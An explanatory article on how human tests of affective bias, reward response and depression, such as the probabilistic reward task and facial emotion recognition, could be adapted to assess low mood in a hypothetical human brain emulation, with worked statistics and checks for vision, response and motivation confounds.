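# Human tests of emotional bias, reward response and depression for human brain emulations

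## Human brain emulations, low mood and the tests carried over from animals

A human brain emulation is a proposed computer model that would reproduce the causal processes of one person's brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has built one. The plan, also called whole brain emulation or mind uploading, is to scan a brain in fine detail, work out from the scan how its cells connect and respond, and run the result as software. The original is the person whose brain is scanned.

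If an emulation could feel anything, it could presumably feel bad, and its makers would want to know. They could ask it, but scanning and modelling might leave an early emulation with impaired speech or a poor grasp of its own state, so its answers could be missing or hard to trust. Researchers who study mood in animals use tests that don't depend on verbal reports. Some of these tests have close human versions, which are natural candidates for use on an emulation. Nearly everything known about the tests comes from living people and animals, so any claim about what they would show in an emulation is an inference.

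### What counts as an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, down to a chosen level of biophysical detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could copy the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none.

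The same presumably goes for mood. A model trained on a gloomy diary would write gloomy sentences, but these would be evidence about the diary. An emulation's gloomy sentences would at least come from a copy of the brain mechanisms that produced gloom in the original person.

The shorter web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists the minimum requirements for a model to count as a brain emulation: nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of the connections between them (a connectome), a variety of cell types, neurons that are at least simple spiking units, and timing fine enough to follow the spikes. The list does not include neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that adjust how whole populations of neurons respond. Most current brain models leave them out too. Common antidepressants act on these chemicals, so a model could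 meet the minimum and still lack much of what mood seems to depend on.

### Where the work stands in late 2026

By that standard, human work has barely begun. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The largest piece mapped down to single synapses is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, or 0.00007 percent of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreaders have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Recording activity is even harder. When they wrote, no team had recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons simultaneously at single-cell resolution, and they expect this to remain extremely difficult in mammals for the foreseeable future. The makers of a human emulation would therefore have to infer how most of its neurons behave from their wiring and molecules, and could make many errors in doing so.

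Work on fruit flies is much further along. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain's *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* presented a complete wiring map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons. It is the largest brain map so far, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. Six months earlier, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) had described a model of about 140,000 fly neurons that steers a simulated body towards food, stops to groom off virtual dust, and eats. The model largely lacks internal state, plasticity, learning and hormonal changes, as the company acknowledges, and these are most of what a study of mood would need.

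Other scientists doubted how much of the fly's behaviour came from its brain. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a simulated worm's nervous system to the same kind of fly body and got the fly to walk using deep reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, agreed in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the company's model is "not a full blown copy of a fly". Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, was blunter about the demonstrations that followed the September map: "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring map gives the number of synapses between two neurons but leaves out their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of the cells.

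The worm-driven fly is a warning for mood testing too. If engineers train the link between an emulated brain and its body until the behaviour looks normal, a normal score on a mood test may reflect the training and be weak evidence about the brain.

The newest large human project is at Stanford. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported on 2 November that an institute there will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, which it hopes to collect from roughly 100 people over five years. The scanners cannot pick out single neurons and the data will come from many brains, so by the definitions above, Stanford's "digital twin" would look more like a simulation than an emulation of any one person.

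### Damaged emulations and what their makers would owe them

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) surveys the moral problems that brain emulation would raise, including some that concern the first attempts. Anders Sandberg, a philosopher then at Oxford who had trained in computational neuroscience, explained in an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that errors in the first scans could produce brain-damaged emulations, and that people would then owe those emulations care.

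Sandberg expects no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it. Sandberg therefore recommends treating emulated people as if they feel, as a precaution, because a suffering human emulation would be as bad as a suffering human. By this reasoning, a botched emulation should be treated as a patient. Its makers might have no right to switch it off, and Sandberg is unsure whether they could store it and try again for a better version. Scanning would probably have destroyed the original brain, so there may be no healthy person to go back to.

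Such cases may not be rare. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes research on brain emulation, counts the discarding of imperfect emulations during model selection among the field's ethical problems, which suggests that developers would produce a number of bad copies before a good one. The emulations would also be vulnerable. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) quotes Sandberg's observation that anyone with access to the system could erase or change an emulation's mental states, and compares an emulation's dependence on others to that of a very small child.

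Chomanski also describes an objection to the starting point from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, that consciousness might depend on the particular electrical and chemical hardware of neurons. In that case, a model that copies only the pattern of activity might feel nothing. This would remove the duty only for someone confident that Mandelbaum is right, and Sandberg's caution is meant for people who lack that confidence.

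Sandberg told Live Science that the way to make progress on software suffering may be to build a human emulation and ask it whether it is conscious and in pain. But he also told Gizmodo that emulations might "have existences not worth experiencing or be unable to express" their wishes. Asking would not work for an emulation with both problems, even though it would need help the most.

### Depression, low mood, anhedonia and affective bias

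Everyone goes through low mood, a state of sadness, emptiness or discouragement that can last an hour or months. Clinical depression, which psychiatrists call major depressive disorder, is a cluster of symptoms. *A Review of Translational Behavioral Assays in Depression Research* (Sabherwal, Peña and colleagues, 2026) lists depressed mood, anhedonia, changes in weight, disturbed sleep, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, impaired thinking, psychomotor changes (slowed or agitated movement) and thoughts of suicide. The standard American diagnostic manual requires at least five such symptoms over the same two weeks, including depressed mood or anhedonia, so two people with the diagnosis can have few symptoms in common. Some of these symptoms, most obviously weight change, could hardly appear in an emulation without a realistic body.

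Anhedonia is reduced interest or pleasure in things that used to be rewarding. The word covers both enjoying things less and being less willing to pursue them, and a person may have more of one than the other.

Affective bias is a mood-related shift in perception, memory or decision-making. Someone with low mood may read a neutral face as sad, or expect the worse of two possible outcomes. Affective bias is not on the clinical list of symptoms, but researchers can measure it without asking about mood, so it matters for an emulation that cannot answer reliably.

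### Animal tests and their human versions

People can also take three of the tests used to measure emotional bias and reward response in animals. In the judgement bias task, an animal learns that one signal means a good outcome and another a worse one, and the experimenter then presents a signal halfway between them. In the affective bias test, a rat learns to link one cue with a reward in its normal state and another cue with an equal reward under a drug or stress, and later chooses between the two cues. In the probabilistic reward task, an animal must tell apart two similar stimuli, and the experimenter tracks whether it comes to favour the one rewarded more often.

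The two best-known rodent tests have no close human equivalent. In the forced swim test, an experimenter puts a rat or mouse in a tank of water that it cannot leave and times how long it floats without struggling. Antidepressants shorten this time. Sabherwal and colleagues point out that no human task has the same structure. In the sucrose preference test, the animal can drink from a bottle of plain water or one of sugar water, and stressed animals tend to show a weaker preference for the sugar water. Clinicians rarely measure anhedonia this way in people, and instead ask about hobbies, food and company. In the nearest human test, people sip sugar solutions and report when they notice sweetness and how pleasant it is, whereas the rodent test measures how much the animal drinks.

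Sabherwal and colleagues screened 5,593 records, read 86 studies in full, and identified ten tasks whose human and rodent versions have a comparable structure.

| Task | What people do | What Sabherwal and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement bias | Classify a tone that falls between two learned tones | People with mood or anxiety disorders chose the high-reward answer less often |
| Continuous performance | Watch a stream of letters for an A followed by a K | Depressed patients were as accurate as others, with more variable reaction times |
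| Probabilistic reward | Tell a long cartoon mouth from a short one | Depressed patients leaned less towards the better-paid answer |
| Probabilistic reversal learning | Pick the pattern that usually pays, then adapt when it changes | Patients learned normally but abandoned a right choice after about 30 percent of misleading losses, against 10 percent in controls |
| Effort for rewards | Choose between easy, low-paid and hard, high-paid key pressing | People with more anhedonia chose the hard option less often |
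| Paired associates learning | Remember which box held which pattern | Depressed patients made more errors, and improved only partly on recovery |
| Cognitive effort | Choose how many locations to memorise for points | Depressed patients were as accurate as others but chose the harder option less often |
| Card sorting | Find a hidden rule that changes without warning | 82 percent of people with low mood finished all stages, against all controls |
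| Sweet taste | Sip sugar solutions of rising strength | Depressed patients needed more sugar to notice sweetness |
| Affective bias | React to happy words and ignore sad ones, then the reverse | Depressed patients did worse when happy words were the target |

Sabherwal and colleagues rank the probabilistic reward task and the sweet taste test as the closest matches between species, because both have nearly the same readout in each species and results from depressed patients as well as stressed rodents. They want more clinical work on judgement bias, and they list the human version as not yet validated in patients with depression. In the affective bias row, people sort words while rats dig in sawdust or shredded paper for sugar pellets, so the two procedures have little in common. The review included only tasks with a rodent version, so its ten tasks leave out naming the emotion in a face,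 a common human measure of affective bias.

The review is more useful as a catalogue than as a measure of how strong the findings are, because the team did not grade the quality of the studies or pool their results. The review also gives the number of included studies as 62 in one place and 44 in another.

The human versions of these tests are attractive for emulations mainly because human participants can say how they feel. When a stressed rat responds to the halfway tone as if it signalled a bad outcome, the experimenter can only infer a low state from the earlier stress. Sabherwal and colleagues note that animal models cannot capture guilt, worthlessness or suicidal thoughts. A person can do the same task and fill in a mood questionnaire in the same hour.

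Questionnaires sometimes correct what researchers would infer from a task alone. In one human version of the judgement bias task, the wrong response to a tone could bring an unpleasant noise. People who leaned towards avoiding the noise were more anxious, even after the researchers controlled for depressed mood. From the task alone, the researchers could easily have mistaken this bias for a sign of depression. In another study, which measured how hard people would push a joystick for a reward, those with high anhedonia scores on a questionnaire pushed as hard as everyone else. The questionnaire thus provided evidence against using the joystick game as a test of anhedonia.

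Researchers therefore calibrate the test on people, by measuring how closely scores correlate with reported mood. Using it on an emulation whose own reports are in doubt means assuming that copying preserved this relation, which nobody can check yet.

### Four tools for reading the scores

Research on these tests leans on a few statistical ideas. The numbers in the examples are invented.

Response bias is the tendency to give one answer more than another, whatever the screen shows. Discriminability is how well someone tells the two stimuli apart. Take a probabilistic reward task with 50 long mouths, which pay more often (the "rich" stimulus), and 50 short ones (the "lean" stimulus). One player gets 45 rich and 35 lean trials right. A second gets 40 of each right. Both score 80 out of 100, yet only the first has learned to favour the better-paid answer. Researchers separate the two with a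 pair of formulas:

log b (response bias) = ½ log₁₀ [(rich right × lean wrong) ÷ (rich wrong × lean right)]

log d (discriminability) = ½ log₁₀ [(rich right × lean right) ÷ (rich wrong × lean wrong)]

The first player has a response bias of 0.29 and a discriminability of 0.66. The second has a bias of 0 and a discriminability of 0.60. Sabherwal and colleagues report that human studies typically find a bias of about 0.2 to 0.3. A third player, who cannot see the difference and guesses, gets 25 of each right and scores 0 on both measures. If an emulation scored like the second player, researchers would ask whether it cares about the reward, but if it scored like the third, they would first suspect its eyesight.

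The drift-diffusion model uses reaction times as well as choices. It treats a quick two-way decision as a running total of noisy evidence, which starts between two boundaries and changes until it reaches one. The boundary it reaches determines the answer, and the reaction time is the time it takes to get there plus a short time for seeing the stimulus and pressing the button. The drift rate is the speed and direction in which the evidence builds up. Sabherwal and colleagues describe it as the amount of prior evidence a person requires, which fits other parts of the model better. A person can favour an answer because the evidence drifts towards that boundary or because the total starts closer to it.

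Suppose the boundaries lie one unit above and one unit below zero, and the noise has a standard deviation of one unit after a second. Someone who starts at zero with a drift of 0.5 units per second will choose the upper answer, say "high reward", 73 percent of the time. So will someone with no drift who starts at 0.46, but their timing will differ. The first person takes 0.92 seconds on average for either answer, while the second takes 0.62 seconds to say "high" and 1.24 to say "low". In mood research, the first case corresponds to a person who weighs an ambiguous tone differently, and the second to a person who was already leaning towards an answer before the tone began.

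The standardized mean difference is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If healthy people average a response bias of 0.25 and depressed people 0.15, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.20, the standardized difference is 0.10 ÷ 0.20, or 0.5, which is usually considered a medium-sized effect. The two groups would still overlap heavily. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen healthy person would score higher than a randomly chosen depressed person only about 64 percent of the time, so a single low score would be weak evidence that someone is depressed.

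Test-retest reliability is how well people's scores match between two occasions, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect one. It matters a lot for an emulation because its score would naturally be compared with the original's score from before the scan. Suppose the original scored 0.25 and the emulation scores 0.05, on a test where people's scores have a standard deviation of 0.20. If the reliability is 0.5, an unchanged person's score would usually move by no more than about 0.39 in either direction between two sittings (a 95 percent range), so the drop of 0.20 means very little. If the reliability is 0.9, the range shrinks to about 0.18, and the same drop would deserve a closer look.

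## Checking that an emulation can perceive, respond and care about the reward

Even a large, repeatable drop from the original's score does not necessarily mean that the emulation has low mood. All of these tests require the emulation to see or hear something, answer in time, understand the task and want the reward, and a problem with any of these can lower the score. The order of the checks matters because an emulation that cannot see the screen will also fail to follow written instructions, and one whose button presses are not recorded correctly will seem not to want the reward.

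No agreed set of checks exists yet. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes a standard battery that covers eyesight, movement, memory, language and much else, and also measures how the simulated neurons fire. It defines fidelity as how closely the emulation matches the original, so the emulation's scores should match the original's, even where those are low. If the original was dyslexic, a faithful emulation will be too. The original therefore has to take the same tests before the scan. Linssen and Koene add that nobody yet knows which tests are necessary or what scores would be good enough.

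They also see a case for running the first battery right after the upload. Leaving a biological body behind may change what someone wants and even their personality, which would confuse later comparisons. But low mood might take weeks to develop, so the first battery would probably work better as a baseline for mood than as a diagnosis.

### Sight and hearing

An emulation with poor simulated eyesight would misname some emotions in faces, presumably most often when the expressions are faint. If it missed faint smiles, a tester could mistake this for the tendency to read ambiguous faces more negatively, which Bland, Roiser and colleagues (2016), in *EMOTICOM*, describe as common in depression.

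Some faults are much narrower than poor eyesight. S.M. is a woman with a genetic disease that destroyed nearly all of her amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, on both sides of her brain. Adolphs, Tranel and colleagues (1995), in *Fear and the Human Amygdala*, showed her 39 photographs of faces and asked her to rate from 0 to 5 how happy, sad, disgusted, angry, afraid and surprised each one looked. Twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain and seven healthy people did the same. S.M.'s ratings of fear in frightened faces and surprise in surprised ones were five standard deviations below the average of the brain-damaged group. Her ratings of anger were three standard deviations below that average, and her other ratings were normal.

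The team had looked for simpler explanations. S.M. had normal eyesight and recognised all 19 acquaintances in another test. She could say what frightens people and sorted 28 emotion words into sensible groups. Some brain-damaged controls rated the faces normally despite poor eyesight or gaps in their field of view.

Ten years later, the group reported a simpler cause in *A mechanism for impaired fear recognition after amygdala damage* (2005). S.M. did not look at people's eyes of her own accord, and the eyes are the most important feature for recognising fear. When the researchers told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear normally, but according to BioEd Online she needed constant reminding.

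This suggests an easy check for an emulation. Its makers could presumably record where its simulated eyes point, then repeat the face task with a reminder to look at the eyes of each face. If the score recovered, the fault would be in where the emulation had looked, and its makers could infer little about its mood from the first score.

S.M. is only one patient, and *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* notes that half of the reported patients with amygdala damage recognise fear normally. The fault can also be limited to faces. *Spared ability to recognise fear from static and moving whole-body cues* describes two patients with amygdala damage who were as good as healthy people at identifying fear from body posture and movement. An emulation that recognises fear from bodies but not from faces probably has a problem with faces rather than a general problem recognising fear.

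Ordinary eye tests would miss many such problems. In *Both identity and non-identity face perception tasks predict developmental prosopagnosia*, Bennetts, Gregory and Bate (2024) gave eight face tasks to 75 controls and 30 people with lifelong face blindness, a severe difficulty in recognising people by their faces. The face-blind group did worse on both identity tasks and on one of the two tasks in each of the other areas (emotion, age and gender, and spotting a face in a scene). Yet none of them had pervasive trouble with the letter chart, contrast test and shape-matching tests used to screen their vision.

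A normal score can mislead too. In *Impaired holistic coding of facial expression and facial identity in congenital prosopagnosia*, Palermo, Willis and colleagues (2011) tested 12 face-blind people who named expressions normally but were worse at taking in a face as a whole, so they may have relied on single features. Bate and Bennetts (2015) review such cases in *The independence of expression and identity in face-processing* and recommend examining how patients process faces as well as how many answers they get right. They also recommend testing with moving faces. One patient, H.J.A., was worse than normal at reading expressions in photographs but did significantly better when the faces moved.

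EMOTICOM is a set of 16 tests of emotion, motivation and social judgement that Bland and colleagues gave to 200 healthy adults. Its face task includes a control condition in which people judge whether a face belongs to a child, a young adult, a middle-aged person or an elderly person. The team added this condition as a baseline for brain imaging, but it would also help in testing an emulation, because one that misjudges both age and emotion probably cannot see faces properly. S.M. might well have passed it, though, since she had no trouble recognising people, so the tester would still need to check where the emulation looks.

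In tasks that use tones, the emulation should likewise show that it can tell the two learned tones apart before it hears any ambiguous tone.

### Damage can look like depression, or hide it

Depression has only a small effect on how well people recognise emotions overall. In *Meta-analysis of emotion recognition deficits in major depressive disorder*, Dalili, Penton-Voak and colleagues (2014) pooled 22 samples and found a standardized mean difference of 0.16. Brain damage can have a much larger effect. In *Facial emotion recognition and judgment of affective scenes in Parkinson's disease*, Salfi, Toro and colleagues (2024) showed 60 faces to 40 patients and 40 healthy people of similar age. The patients named 69 percent of the emotions correctly and the healthy people 79 percent, a standardized difference of about 0.7. The gap remained when the team adjusted for depression and anxiety scores.

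The gap may be even larger for stroke. *A meta-analytic review of social cognitive function following stroke* (Adams, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets on social abilities, with 937 patients and 1,630 other people. The effect for social perception was a correlation of 0.55, or a standardized difference of about 1.3 if the groups are equal in size. Damage is therefore the first thing to suspect if an emulation's total score on a face task is low.

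Results vary widely around these averages. Davlasheridze, Rafsten and colleagues (2025), in *Social cognitive function in stroke survivors*, reviewed 62 studies and found rates of impaired emotion recognition from 7 to 100 percent. In one group of 230 patients, 77 were impaired. For Parkinson's disease, Yeshua, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Social cognition in Parkinson’s disease*, found that about half the studies of total scores detected an impairment. Many of the stroke studies also excluded people with aphasia (loss of language), sensory loss or earlier depression, and a badly damaged emulation might have all three.

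Damage can also make someone seem more cheerful on a test. Patients with either condition tend to have the most trouble recognising negative emotions, and people with Parkinson's usually recognise happy faces about as well as anyone. One EMOTICOM bias score is accuracy on happy faces minus accuracy on sad ones. Salfi and colleagues' patients got 94 percent of the happy faces and 63 percent of the sad ones right, against 97 and 76 percent for the controls. The EMOTICOM formula would rate the patients 10 points more positive than the controls, although the patients had scored higher for depression on a questionnaire. The same kind of damage in an emulation could hide a low mood.

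Missing dopamine is a particular worry. *Social Symptoms of Parkinson's Disease* describes a study in which patients had more trouble recognising emotions off their dopamine medication than on it. Most current brain models leave out dopamine, and an emulation built the same way might start out somewhat like an unmedicated Parkinson's patient.

In *Clinical correlates of social cognition after an ischemic stroke*, stroke patients recognised emotions as well as healthy people did. Patients with more symptoms of depression were better at recognising sadness and worse at recognising fear. A face task may therefore still be informative about mood after brain damage, provided that the person can read faces.

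### Reliable and timely responses

Slowed movement is a symptom of depression, so a slow or unreliable link between an emulated brain and its virtual hand could easily be mistaken for depression. Random errors can also make reward scores look like those of a depressed person. The player in the earlier example got 45 rich and 35 lean trials right and had a response bias of 0.29. If a faulty link replaced 30 percent of the presses with random ones, the player would on average get 39 rich and 32 lean trials right, and the response bias would drop to 0.15. A tester who looked only at the bias might conclude that the player had lost interest in the reward. But discriminability would also drop, from 0.66 to 0.40, which should prompt the tester to check the equipment.

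Researchers face a similar problem with Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disease that impairs movement and often brings depression. For *Different depression*, McLauchlan, Lancaster and colleagues (2022) recruited 51 people with the Huntington's gene and 26 controls. In one task, people pressed a key as fast as they could to win points, and the points on offer rose over four blocks of 30 trials. To correct for motor impairment, the team scored people against their own practice block and included a clinical rating of motor disability in the analysis. Patients with higher depression scores were still slower and sped up less as the points rose. The correction had limits, since motor impairment kept five patients from completing the task.

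EMOTICOM's money task uses a different correction, in which testers subtract a person's reaction time when money is at stake from their time on neutral trials. Subtraction suits a fault that adds a fixed delay to every response, while proportional scoring suits one that slows every response by the same factor. Suppose the original takes 400 milliseconds without a reward and 360 with one, a gain of 40 milliseconds or 10 percent. If a lag in the link adds 400 milliseconds to every response, the emulation takes 800 and 760. Subtraction still gives 40 milliseconds, but the proportional gain falls to 5 percent, which could look like weaker motivation. If the emulation instead takes twice as long over everything, its times are 800 and 720. The proportional gain is still 10 percent, but subtraction gives 80 milliseconds, which makes the emulation look unusually keen. Testers should therefore measure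 the lag of the link separately before they choose a correction.

Testers also need to know how fast the emulation is running, because Linssen and Koene point out that it could run faster or slower than real time. At a tenth of normal speed, a face shown on the screen for one second would last only a tenth of a second for the emulation. Testers would have to scale all display times and deadlines to the emulation's speed.

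A computer simulates a brain in small time steps. Linssen and Koene warn that if the steps are too long, neurons can fire in unison when they should not. They suggest comparing versions of an emulation that use different step lengths and levels of numerical precision. A mood score that changed with the step length would suggest a software fault. The drawback of running several versions is that each one might be someone who can suffer.

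### Understanding the task

An emulation that has misunderstood the task may look indifferent or pessimistic. If it does not realise that its answers earn rewards, it has no reason to favour the answer with the larger reward. If it has mixed up the two buttons in a judgement bias task, its optimistic answers to ambiguous tones will be scored as pessimistic. This mistake is easy to spot because the emulation will also get nearly all the clear examples wrong, whereas an emulation with poor hearing would answer them more as if it were guessing.

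The studies of brain damage include some good precautions. Before people rated any faces, Adolphs and colleagues discussed each emotion word with examples and checked that they could describe situations that fitted it. Salfi and colleagues gave four unscored practice trials. In one EMOTICOM task, a face shows how confident a computer partner is in its answer. People first pick the more confident face from each of several pairs, so the tester knows that they can read the cue. With an emulation that has aphasia, the tester would have to rely on demonstrations and very clear examples.

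Someone can understand the rules of a task but still be unable to learn from the results. McLauchlan and colleagues had people learn by trial and error which of two Chinese characters was correct more often. The Huntington's patients took longer than controls to reach the required standard, but their depression scores were unrelated to how well they learned from reward. Slow learning would therefore be poor evidence of low mood in an emulation with similar damage. Testers could first train the emulation to a fixed standard on an easy version of the task, and compare the number of trials it needed with the number the original person needed.

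It would also help to test whether the emulation knows which choice earns a reward separately from whether it wants the reward. The tester could use two shapes, one that always earns a reward and one that never does, and ask the emulation to point to the one that does. Answering correctly takes knowledge but hardly any desire for the reward. If the emulation points to the right shape but does not choose it when it can win something, it has probably understood the game, and the tester should check whether it cares about the reward.

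### A reward that matters

An emulation without a body cannot eat the usual treats and may have nothing to spend money on. Points are the simplest substitute, and the Huntington's study offers some evidence that they can work. McLauchlan and colleagues told participants that their expenses did not depend on their performance, so the points were worth no money. People still responded faster as the points rose. Practice may explain part of this, because the higher values came in later blocks.

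In EMOTICOM, people could earn a real bonus of up to £10. Other researchers use hypothetical money, for example by asking whether someone would prefer £1 now or £5 in a month. Neither Bland and colleagues nor McLauchlan and colleagues tested the same people with both real and imaginary money, so their studies cannot show how much less imaginary money motivates people. The difference might be greater for an emulation. Imaginary money presumably appeals to people partly because they know what real money buys, and an emulation might remember this but feel that it no longer applied to them.

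Motivation to work also depends on what the emulation could do instead. In another EMOTICOM task, people picked the odd one out of four squares for less and less pay. They could stop whenever they liked, but had to stay seated facing the screen until 20 minutes were up. About 57 percent carried on to the end, so the team could not find how low the pay had to be for them to stop. Avoiding boredom is a likely reason they continued. An emulation in an empty virtual room might also work for almost no reward, and so look well motivated even if it felt terrible.

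Access to activities or people may be the most natural reward. Before the scan, the original could list favourites, such as an album or an hour with a particular friend. But direct evidence is limited, since neither EMOTICOM nor the Huntington's battery used company or activities as a reward. Any visits used as rewards should be in addition to the emulation's usual contact with friends, because cutting it off from them until it performs well could cause the low mood that the tester is looking for.

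Asking the emulation whether it wants the reward would not be enough to establish whether it does. McLauchlan and colleagues also gave patients and controls a questionnaire about how strongly they respond to rewards, and the two groups' answers did not differ reliably. Among the patients, depression scores were related to effort on the reaction-time task but not to the questionnaire answers.

Unlike most problems that the other checks look for, such as poor eyesight, indifference to rewards is a symptom of depression. A tester who rejected every emulation that did not care about the prize would therefore reject the ones with the worst anhedonia. It would be better to try several things that the original person used to enjoy. If the emulation will work for music but not for points, the tester can run the reward task with music. If it will not work for anything, the task cannot go ahead. The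 refusal may be a sign of anhedonia, but it could also come from a fault in the modelled dopamine system, which plays a central part in effort for rewards, and the tester could not tell which from the task alone.

The table adapts these human methods for the person running the tests, but nobody has tried them on an emulation. "Matches the original" means that the emulation's score differs from the original's by no more than the original's own scores would normally vary between two sittings.

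| Check | What to do | Go on if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight or hearing | Use a letter chart and shape matching, or ask which of the two learned tones is playing | The score matches the original's | Stop every task that uses this sense; repair it or use another sense |
| Faces (for face tasks only) | Ask for ages, then for clear emotions in still and moving faces; repeat with a reminder to look at the eyes | Scores match the original's, and the reminder makes no difference | Do not read the face score as mood; use voices, body postures or a task without faces |
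| Response | Ask for plain, unrewarded button presses; measure the lag of the link and use the emulation's own clock | Presses are steady, with few misses or random answers | Stop timed tasks; fix the link, or use untimed choices if the answers are at least accurate |
| Understanding | Give very clear examples, then ask which shape pays | Nearly all answers are right | Demonstrate again; stop if the errors continue |
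| Reward | Offer several things the original enjoyed, with something tolerable to do instead of working | The emulation works harder for at least one of them than for nothing | Skip reward tasks, record possible anhedonia and look for other evidence |

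## Recognizing emotion in faces

An emulation that passes the checks on sight, faces and button presses could take the facial expression recognition task, in which people name the emotion in faces whose expressions range from almost blank to intense. The fainter expressions are the most useful for studying mood because they are ambiguous enough to be interpreted as negative.

### The standard task

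*Catechol-O-methyltransferase activity does not influence emotional processing in men* (Martens, Dalton and colleagues, 2022) used the standard version of the task. Each face appears for half a second before the screen goes blank. The person presses one of seven buttons (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise or neutral) as quickly and accurately as possible. Software produces the fainter expressions by blending a neutral face with a full emotion, so a 10 percent sad face looks almost neutral. The task shows 250 faces in random order. Ten are neutral, and the other 240 are four examples of each of the six emotions at each of ten intensities, from 10 to 100 percent. The task takes about 20 minutes.

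Healthy people get many of the answers wrong because many of the faces show faint expressions. In Martens and colleagues' study, the 38 healthy men who took a placebo correctly identified the emotion in about 68 percent of the happy faces, 47 percent of the sad ones and 44 percent of the fearful ones. An emulation that missed half the sad faces could therefore be normal.

Scores also depend on the photographs. Many studies use the Pictures of Facial Affect, a 1976 set of black-and-white photographs of mostly white actors. *Validation of the P1vital® Faces Set for Use as Stimuli* (Romano, Vosper and colleagues, 2022) presents a newer set with colour photographs of actors from more varied backgrounds. The 61 people who did the task with both sets were more accurate with the new one for all six emotions. Their accuracy stopped improving at 60 percent intensity with the new faces and at 80 percent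 with the old ones. In both sets they recognised happiness best and fear worst, and mostly mistook faint expressions for neutral ones.

If the original took the test with the old photographs and the emulation took it with the new ones, the emulation might seem to have improved when only the photographs had changed. But if both saw the same photographs, the emulation might remember them from before the scan. It would probably be best to use two sets of photographs that show different actors and are matched for difficulty.

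### Telling a bias from poor vision

To measure a bias towards sadness, testers need to count both the sad faces and the other faces that a person calls sad. In the invented example below, the original person takes the test before the scan. One emulation sees the faces well but is more inclined to call them sad. Another fails to see 40 percent of the faces and presses a random button for those.

| | Happy faces right (of 40) | Sad faces right (of 40) | Other faces called sad (of 210) | Discriminability | Response bias |
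|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 | 20 | 21 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Emulation with a bias towards sadness | 24 | 26 | 42 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Emulation with poor vision | 18 | 14 | 25 | 0.73 | 0.37 |

A tester who looked only at the sad faces would conclude that the biased emulation had become better at recognising sadness. A tester who looked only at the false "sad" answers would suspect both emulations of low mood. Ramli, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Negative bias in encoding and recall memory in depressed patients*, combine the two counts in a pair of formulas. If H is the share of sad faces that the person calls sad, and F is the share of other faces that the person calls sad, then:

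discriminability = ½ + [(H − F) × (1 + H − F)] ÷ [4H × (1 − F)]

response bias = [H(1 − H) − F(1 − F)] ÷ [H(1 − H) + F(1 − F)]

A discriminability of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect performance. A lower response bias means the person is more inclined to answer "sad". The original has a hit rate (H) of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.1. The biased emulation can tell sad faces from others as well as the original can, but its response bias has dropped from 0.47 to 0.17.

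As in the probabilistic reward task, random guessing also lowers the response bias, to 0.37 in this example. The tester should therefore check discriminability first, and then how often the emulation pressed the other buttons. Guessing adds wrong answers of every kind, while a bias towards sadness adds mainly wrong "sad" answers. An emulation might also press "neutral" whenever it is unsure, which would reduce its false "sad" answers and could hide a bias.

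### A shorter version with happy and sad faces

A quicker task uses 15 faces that change in small steps from clearly happy to clearly sad. The person sees each face three times and answers only "happy" or "sad". The result is the balance point, where the answers switch. *Emotional bias training as a treatment for anxiety and depression* calculates it by dividing the number of "happy" answers by the 45 trials and multiplying by 15. Someone who answers "happy" 27 times has a balance point of 9. Sverdlov, Curcic and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Novel Exploratory Tools, Digital Technologies*, treat 7.5 as no bias and lower numbers as negative bias.

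This version is easier to explain to someone with little language, but poor vision can distort the results badly. An emulation that saw nothing and guessed would score about 7.5, which looks balanced. If the original had scored 9 and the emulation guessed on 40 percent of trials, its score would drop to about 8.4, which could look like a slight shift towards sadness. Someone who sees well will call nearly all the faces at one end of the series happy and nearly all those at the other end sad, so the tester should check the responses at both ends.

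The balance point is also a poor guide to any one person's mood. Penton-Voak, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Emotional recognition training modifies neural response to emotional faces*, measured it in 190 volunteers with raised depression scores. People with higher scores tended to see fewer faces as happy, but the correlation was only −0.18, so the two measures shared about 3 percent of their variation. The link might be stronger in a group that included people with no symptoms.

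### How much depression changes face reading

The meta-analysis by Dalili and colleagues found a small overall loss of accuracy in depression, but the team could not compare bias because few of the 22 studies reported whether patients tended to label ambiguous faces as negative. Depressed people were slightly worse at recognising every emotion except sadness. A bias towards sadness might produce this pattern, because it adds correct answers on sad faces and wrong ones on the rest, as in the invented example.

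Even the small loss of accuracy is uncertain. When Dalili and colleagues adjusted for studies that had probably gone unpublished because they found no difference, the standardized difference fell from 0.16 to 0.08, and the margin of error included zero. They calculated that a study would need about 615 depressed people and 615 others to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.16. The typical study had 21 depressed people and 25 others, which gave it an 8 percent chance. Only three of the studies tested unmedicated patients, so antidepressants could also account for some of the difference.

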